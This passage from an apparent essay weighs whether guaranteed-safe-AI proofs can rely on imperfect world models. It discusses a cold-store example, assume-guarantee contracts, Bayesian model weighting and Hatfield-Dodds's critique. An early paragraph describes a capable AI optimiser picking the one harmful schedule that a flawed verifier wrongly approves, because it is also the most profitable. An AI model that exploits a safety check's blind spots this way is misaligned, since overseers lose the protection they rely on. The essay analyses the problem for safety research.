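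Engineers would need an error rate of about one in 360,000 changes to raise the bound for the changes alone to 99 percent. Demonstrating that rate by testing, with 95 percent confidence, would take about a million changes without a mistake. That is 300 years of operation for one cold store, or a year for 300 identical ones.

The formula also requires ε to stay small whatever the AI system does, and a capable system may violate that requirement. Suppose there are 1,000 possible delivery schedules, and the world model wrongly approves one of them. A system that picks a schedule at random will choose the bad one 0.1 percent of the time. But if the schedules that overload the store are also the most profitable, a system that looks for the most profitable approved schedule will choose the bad one every time, because the verifier correctly rejects all the others that overload the store. Dalrymple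 and colleagues similarly warn that a measure in a safety specification that normally tracks harm can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

### Agreeing only at the interfaces

Two models don't need to agree about everything if they describe different parts of a system. Engineers can connect the parts with an assume-guarantee contract, which *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines as a set of assumptions about a component's inputs together with guarantees about its outputs that hold whenever the assumptions do. The mathematicians Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out when such contracts can be combined. For a component that changes in steps, one has to prove two things:

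- If the component is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.
- Whenever the component is in a safe state, its output meets the guarantee.

When engineers connect several components, they also have to check that each component's assumption follows from the other components' guarantees and whatever the engineers assume about the outside world.

Suppose that each minute the temperature of the cold store moves halfway towards that of the air a cooling unit blows in. The store's contract assumes that this air is below 10 degrees and guarantees that the store stays below 10. The cooling unit's contract assumes that the air the unit takes from the store is below 12 degrees and guarantees that the air it blows out is below 8. The wiring check is easy, because air below 8 is also below 10 and air below 10 is also below 12. If the store starts below 10 and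 the first air is below 8, the store will stay below 10 indefinitely. Each guarantee relies on the other, but only on what the other component did a minute earlier, so the argument is not circular.

One engineer can model the store by treating air as a continuous fluid, while another models the cooling unit by treating air as molecules. Only the temperature passes between the two models, so their assumptions about air are never combined, and the contradiction between them can't be used to prove arbitrary conclusions. Brown and Priest's method of chunks similarly restricts what passes between inconsistent assumptions.

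The wiring check is essential because parts that are stable alone can be unstable together. Suppose two machines each halve their own error every minute, but each also picks up a share of the other's error. If both errors start at 1 and the share is 0.4, both fall to 0.9 after a minute and keep shrinking. If the share is 0.6, both grow by 10 percent a minute. Capucci and Myers include a check of this kind, which they describe as having "enough slack", for systems that change continuously.

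A and B disagree about the same quantity in the same store, so whoever writes the store's contract still has to choose A, B or a range that covers both.

The models must also define their shared quantity in the same way. If the cooling unit's guarantee is about the average temperature of its air, and the store's model requires every part of the air to be below 10 degrees, the numbers will match but the proof won't apply. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes reusable verified modules for AI agents that perform tasks such as making payments, warns that anyone who reuses a module has to preserve the conditions under which it was verified. Such contracts are already standard for checking software and hardware. Capucci and Myers extend the theory to more kinds of system, but leave practical tools for future work.

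### Giving each model a probability

Engineers who can't decide between A and B could instead give each a probability. If they give A 90 percent and B 10 percent, a delivery at 7 degrees has a 10 percent chance of breaking the limit. This is more useful than a refusal, and it also avoids explosion, because nobody asserts both models.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in new situations. They say Bayesian induction, which infers from data how likely each theory is, solves this problem in principle, although exact calculations are usually impractical. But the method works only if one of the candidate theories is close to the truth.

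Suppose A and B each predict the temperature rise as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, centred on 1.5 degrees for A and 3.5 for B. A worn door seal, which neither model includes, makes the real rise 6 degrees. That rise is about 1,100 times as likely under B as under A, so after a single delivery the engineers are 99 percent sure of B. With the store at 5 degrees, they calculate a 7 percent chance that the next delivery will take it to 10 or more. With the worn seal, it will reach 11. More deliveries like this would only make them surer of B.

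The people writing the proof could guard against both models being wrong by reserving some probability for that case. If they reserve 10 percent and know nothing about what would happen in that case, they can guarantee safety with a probability of at most 90 percent. The choice of 10 percent is a judgement that the verifier can't check.

### One underlying physics

Another reply is that A and B contradict each other only because both are simplifications. There is one real store, and one set of physical laws applies to it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience.

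If Carroll is right, a consistent and accurate model of the store exists, but step 2 is about models simple enough to calculate with. Sceptics point out that nobody could predict from the basic laws alone how water freezes into several unusual kinds of ice under high pressure. Physicists get from the basic laws to ice by a series of approximations, and use measurements to choose many of them. Defenders reply that physicists usually know why they can ignore what they leave out. For instance, the gravitational pull between water molecules is far too weak to affect freezing. Both sides seem right, but a proof needs a guaranteed bound on everything left out, and physicists rarely have one for the whole series of approximations.

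General laws can sometimes supply a sound model directly. Suppose the store holds 900 kilograms of goods at 7 degrees, and the delivery is 300 kilograms of similar goods at 25 degrees. By conservation of energy, the average temperature can't rise above 11.5 degrees however the air moves, as long as no heat comes in from outside. By the same calculation, the delivery can't take the average to 10 degrees if the store starts below 5. This limit is stricter than the 6 degrees that covers A and B, but it relies on the door seal keeping heat out rather than on either model being right.

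### Doing without a world model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that requiring a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather drop the world model and do threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why each item would or wouldn't be a problem. He considers formal verification an important part of a portfolio, but thinks its supporters often claim too much.

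He also criticises Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesisers, which he reads as requiring a proof that each piece of DNA is safe for humans. He says such a proof would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that they never meant this. Under their proposal, a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else.

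Omohundro's reply also applies to step 2. If engineers limit what a system can do, they may need to model only one regime. A proof about the synthesiser needs a model of its electronics and of possible tampering, but no model of the human body. The board still has to judge which sequences are safe and whether someone could combine several permitted ones into something harmful, but it can do this without a formal model.

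This reply doesn't address another of Hatfield-Dodds's objections. He says that supporters describe well-understood, closed settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about current and near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. A list of permitted outputs works for a DNA synthesiser but would make a general assistant almost useless.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety assumes something about the world. This applies to threat modelling too. Someone who lists a warm delivery as a threat to the cold store and then dismisses it must have some idea of how much the temperature will rise. Ammann adds that guaranteed safe AI doesn't obviously need more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than the alternatives.

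But a threat modeller can check each hazard in the store with a different model, even if the models contradict each other. She can use B to check whether a delivery will overheat the goods, and A to check whether a cold corner will freeze because warmer air doesn't reach it. Engineers do the same when they assume turbulent flow to choose a pump and laminar flow to check the cooling.

A verifier can use models that disagree if people turn each one into a one-sided claim, such as "the temperature rises by at most 4 degrees" and "it rises by at least 1". These claims are consistent, so a proof can use both. The verifier can then check every combination of events that the model allows, while a threat modeller checks only those she thinks of. Neither will catch a worn door seal if it is missing from the model or the threat modeller's list.
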